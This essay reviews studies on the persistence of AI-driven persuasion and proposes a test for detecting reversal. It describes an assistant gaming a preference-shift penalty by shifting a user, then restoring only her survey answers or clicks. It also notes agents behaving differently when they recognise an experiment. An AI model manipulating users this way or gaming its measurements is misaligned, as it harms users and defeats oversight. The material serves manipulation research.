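Political attitudes mostly drift back by themselves after an AI model shifts them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then had an AI model argue for it in a text conversation. The conversation moved attitudes 12.9 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. When 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, 1.9 points of the shift remained. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month.

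Changes in feelings about political opponents faded faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer toward Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. Most of that effect was gone within a week.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more than the control group. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

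Deeper preferences lasted better, though the follow-up was shorter. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from overall consequences. The 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each chatbot strengthened the moral inclination it argued for, and both shifts were still present at the end. The gap between the two groups in rule-based inclination shrank from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight.

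*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments had not decayed after two weeks. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above the midpoint of a nine-point scale of immorality, and for strictness if the rating was below it. Among the 47 participants who returned, ratings that the chatbot pushed toward leniency averaged 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 just after it and 6.81 two weeks later. Because the chatbot always argued for a more moderate rating, extreme first ratings that drifted toward the middle by chance would look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the sample is small.

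*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) also found a lasting change, in a more general disposition. A conversation with an AI system increased participants' intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they may be wrong, and the increase had not detectably decayed after 14 days. These studies followed people for two weeks rather than months, so it is too early to conclude that such changes outlast political ones.

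When a shift fades by itself, as Bob's did in the toy model, an assistant doesn't have to reverse it to avoid a late penalty. If shifts in attitude faded as they did for Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, a voter whom an assistant moved by 12.9 points before an election would count as moved by only 1.9 points in a survey ten months later.

### What a correction removes

A conversation that rebuts specific false claims can move a belief back to its starting point and beyond. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory they had chosen. In the first, which had 1,092 participants, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued either for the theory or against it. Arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale.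 The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level.

This correction left people more skeptical than they were at the start, rather than restoring their earlier uncertainty. That is welcome when a theory is false, but it would count as a deviation if the baseline were people's initial preferences. Individuals could also end up much further from where they started than the average suggests. In the second experiment, one participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10.

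The misleading conversation may also have had an effect that the correction did not fully undo. Participants who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level. Those who heard the case for it and then the correction ended about 6 points higher than that. This comparison is imprecise because the correction and the conversation that only argued against the theory had different instructions. The researchers took the last rating right after the correction, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted. That rating covered only the one theory, although the misleading conversation had also increased trust in AI and belief in other conspiracy theories.

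The *continued influence effect* is people's tendency to keep relying on retracted information. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes the standard experiment. One group reads a text with a false claim and later a correction, while a control group reads the text without the claim. The corrected group typically does not reach the control group's accuracy or attitudes, which serve here as a natural-shift baseline.

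One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event and find it hard to remove a part that the rest depends on. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested this with 435 participants, who read a news report that made a claim about the cause of a waterworks shutdown and then retracted it. A source's reliability changed how much its statement influenced participants only if they learned about the source before reading the statement. Learning afterwards that a claim came from an unreliable blogger did not weaken its influence.

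Telling people that an assistant is biased may do little to undo its influence. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, an AI tool suggested slanted completions while people wrote about public issues. Their attitudes moved toward the tool's position, and warning them about the bias before or after they used the tool did not reduce the shift. Costello and colleagues' correction may have worked better because it rebutted individual claims as well as discrediting the source.

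A fake video can still influence people who believe a warning that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a fake video of an official admitting to taking a bribe. On a scale from −3 to 3, belief in his guilt averaged 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with a warning that the video was fake, and −0.29 in a control group that could not hear the confession. The warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. Clark and Lewandowsky caution that some participants may have treated the video as evidence because the whole scenario was fictional.

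Retracted information does not always continue to influence people. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments on whether a retracted accusation still affected people's impressions of the accused. One found a small effect and the other two found none.

A restored belief may also slip back. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports that misconceptions corrected by an AI tutor had partly returned within two months. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), conversations held days after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk reduced belief in conspiracy theories about those events. One to two months later, reduced belief in other conspiracy theories appeared in only some analyses. An assistant that restored Ana just before the final measurement could therefore avoid a penalty even if her interest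 was back at 7 a month later.

Most of these corrections dealt with beliefs, which evidence can refute. Refuting the asteroid stories might convince Ana that an impact is unlikely but leave her fascinated by asteroids. None of these experiments tested whether a change in taste or moral inclination could be reversed, though that is the kind of reversal a preference-shift penalty would most often reward.

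### What current tests would catch

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided money between two investment funds, or rated two food supplements. Two groups then talked to the model for at least five turns, while a control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The model had a hidden goal in both AI groups, but the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in only one. Afterwards, participants gave a final view and received offers to act on it, such as signing a petition or donating part of a bonus.

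The model changed beliefs more often than the cards did in finance and public policy, but the results for health were weaker and mixed. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its responses contained manipulative tactics when the researchers asked for them and 8.8% when they did not. The extra tactics did not significantly change what participants in those conversations believed or did.

These measures of behavior would not detect a reversal, because they are taken after the participant reaches a final view and depend on that view. Suppose the model moves a participant's support for a policy from 30 to 80 and then back to 30. The study would record no change of position and would offer the participant a petition against the policy. In the finance task, participants could invest their bonus only in their final allocation. Changing their mind and then changing it back might leave someone more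 or less willing to act, but researchers could not tell why from the data.

The study's transcripts offer a better chance of detection. A second language model checked each response in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false promises. This check would flag a frightening claim even if Gemini later withdrew it, but it would miss a shift produced by other means and could not show whether the participant's mind had changed. In this study, appeals to fear were associated with less change of belief.

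The control group is also an imperfect baseline for natural shift, because the cards were meant to persuade. The study therefore compares the model with another form of persuasion, not with leaving people alone.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral agent or one of two manipulative agents, all based on GPT-4o. Participants considered invented purchases or emotional problems and rated four options, three of them harmful, before and after at least ten turns of conversation. For purchases, they switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with the manipulative agents and 28% with the neutral one (36% in the paper's abstract). For emotional problems, the rates were about 42% and 13%.

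This trial measured stated preferences among hypothetical options. It recorded no real choices, so it could not detect a reversal in behavior, and it had no later follow-up. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that what people report may not match how their thinking or behavior has changed. Asking participants whether the agent had manipulated them wouldn't solve this, since at least three quarters of those who talked to a manipulative agent described it as helpful.

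Some newer tests don't involve human participants. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), simulated users held six-turn conversations with ten AI models, and another model judged the AI models' behavior on 809 measures. Such a test can flag manipulative behavior, but it can't detect a reversal in a person's mind because it doesn't measure people's minds.

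### Restoring the answers instead of the mind

In practice, a penalty has to use an estimate $\hat\theta_t$ of Ana's preference state, drawn from her survey answers or predicted choices. It is then

$$\lambda\, d(\hat\theta_t, b_t),$$

and the assistant gains by returning the estimate to the baseline whether or not $\theta_t$ follows.

Suppose the company bases a final-state penalty on a survey in the fifth period. Raising Ana's interest and restoring it in time earns 32 clicks, as before. If the assistant can instead get her to answer 4 while her interest stays at 7, it earns 35 clicks at any penalty weight. Just before the survey, it might tell her about enthusiasts who spend every night outdoors, so that her own interest seems modest.

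Using her clicks as the estimate reduces the assistant's gain from the trick. Ana then has to click like someone whose interest is at 4, which loses the assistant 3 clicks in the fifth period. But the assistant can make her do this by hiding astronomy articles for one period. It earns 32, the same as if it had actually restored her interest, and her interest is still at 7 when the next period begins.

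The persuasion experiments show how far different measures of the same person can diverge. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post before and after a conversation with an AI model. With three of the four models, arguments for a conspiracy theory clearly raised private belief but had little effect on what people said they would post. A penalty based on posts would have missed most of that shift. Teng and colleagues found that participants' judgments of immorality changed without a consistent change in how much punishment they thought the offender deserved. Even in the 2022 simulation, the estimates were least reliable for the recommenders that had shifted preferences most.

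### A test that could detect reversal

A test needs an agent with an incentive to restore people's original views. Researchers could reward an agent for donations people make to a charity halfway through a conversation, and penalize it for any difference between their first and last ratings of that charity. Training the agent on this objective would show whether the incentive leads it to shift people's views and then restore them, while instructing it to do so would show only whether it can.

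The researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups:

- People in the main group talk to the agent for 20 minutes and rate the charity every few turns.
- An early-stop group does the same, but the software ends the conversation halfway, and participants go on giving ratings.
- A third group talks to the agent for the full time but gives ratings only before and after.
- The control group never meets the agent. It does an unrelated task, with the same ratings and the same chance to donate at the same times.

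Researchers can copy a simulated user at the peak of a shift but not a real person, so the early-stop group shows how fast ratings fall back without the agent. The third group shows whether asking questions often changes the answers. The agent should not have access to the ratings or their schedule, or it could prepare people for them.

Repeated measurement is practical. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports an experiment that measured voting preferences after each of three exposures to biased content. Its index of the shift rose from 72.1% after the first exposure to 91.2% after the second and 98.6% after the third, a progression that a single rating at the end would have missed.

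For a participant with ratings $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_T$, a simple score for reversal is

$$R = \max_t |y_t - y_0| - |y_T - y_0|.$$

Someone whose ratings go from 40 to 70 and back to 42 scores 28. Ratings fluctuate by chance, so people in the control group will also score above zero. The evidence for a reversal is therefore the difference between the groups' average scores. That evidence would be stronger if the main group also donated more than the control group but gave similar final ratings.

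The donation has to be real and final, and the software has to record when it happens. A follow-up two weeks later would show whether the restored ratings hold. If the agent had influenced only people's answers, those answers might move back toward their actual views after the conversation ends.

The follow-up conflicts with the duty to debrief people whom researchers have misled. Costello and colleagues corrected every misled participant before the participant left, and such a debriefing would change what a later survey measures. Researchers could choose a harmless subject and, if an ethics board agreed, postpone the full debriefing until after the follow-up.

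Detecting a large temporary shift would take few participants. The confidence intervals that Costello and colleagues report imply that changes in belief vary between people with a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, so about 64 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Showing that the final ratings match takes far more people, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. To have the same chance of establishing that two groups differ by less than 3 points, researchers need about 760 people in each.

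In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, 83.7% of participants came back after a week. At that rate, the researchers would need to recruit about 910 people per group, or 3,640 in total. If they paid £12 an hour for a half-hour session and a six-minute follow-up, plus a £1 bonus that participants could donate, participant payments would total about £29,000. Platform fees, staff time and training the agent would add to that. About 69% of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants responded to a follow-up after five to ten months. With that response rate, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,100 people per group.

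The table shows which measurements would reveal each kind of behavior.

| What the agent does | Ratings before and after | Ratings during | Donations during | Ratings two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts people and leaves them there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the shift fades |
| Shifts people, then restores them | No | Yes | If the offer comes while the shift lasts | Only if the restoration doesn't hold |
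| Shifts people, then restores only their ratings | No | Yes | If the offer comes while the shift lasts | If their answers drift back |
| Helps people but keeps the help from changing them | No | No | No | No |

The last row describes the tutor whose lessons are too dull to interest Ana. Her ratings would stay level throughout, like those of someone who never had a lesson. To detect this, researchers would need another comparison group that received the same help from an agent without a penalty.

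A 20-minute session would also miss manipulation that takes months, and a rating scale misses anything its questions don't cover. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study, an AI system helped people judge whether news items were accurate, but they became worse at judging without its help. A survey of only their beliefs would have shown the improvement but not the decline. An agent that recognized the experiment might behave differently in it than with ordinary users. Even a clear reversal would not show whether people wanted to keep the view or taste the agent took away.
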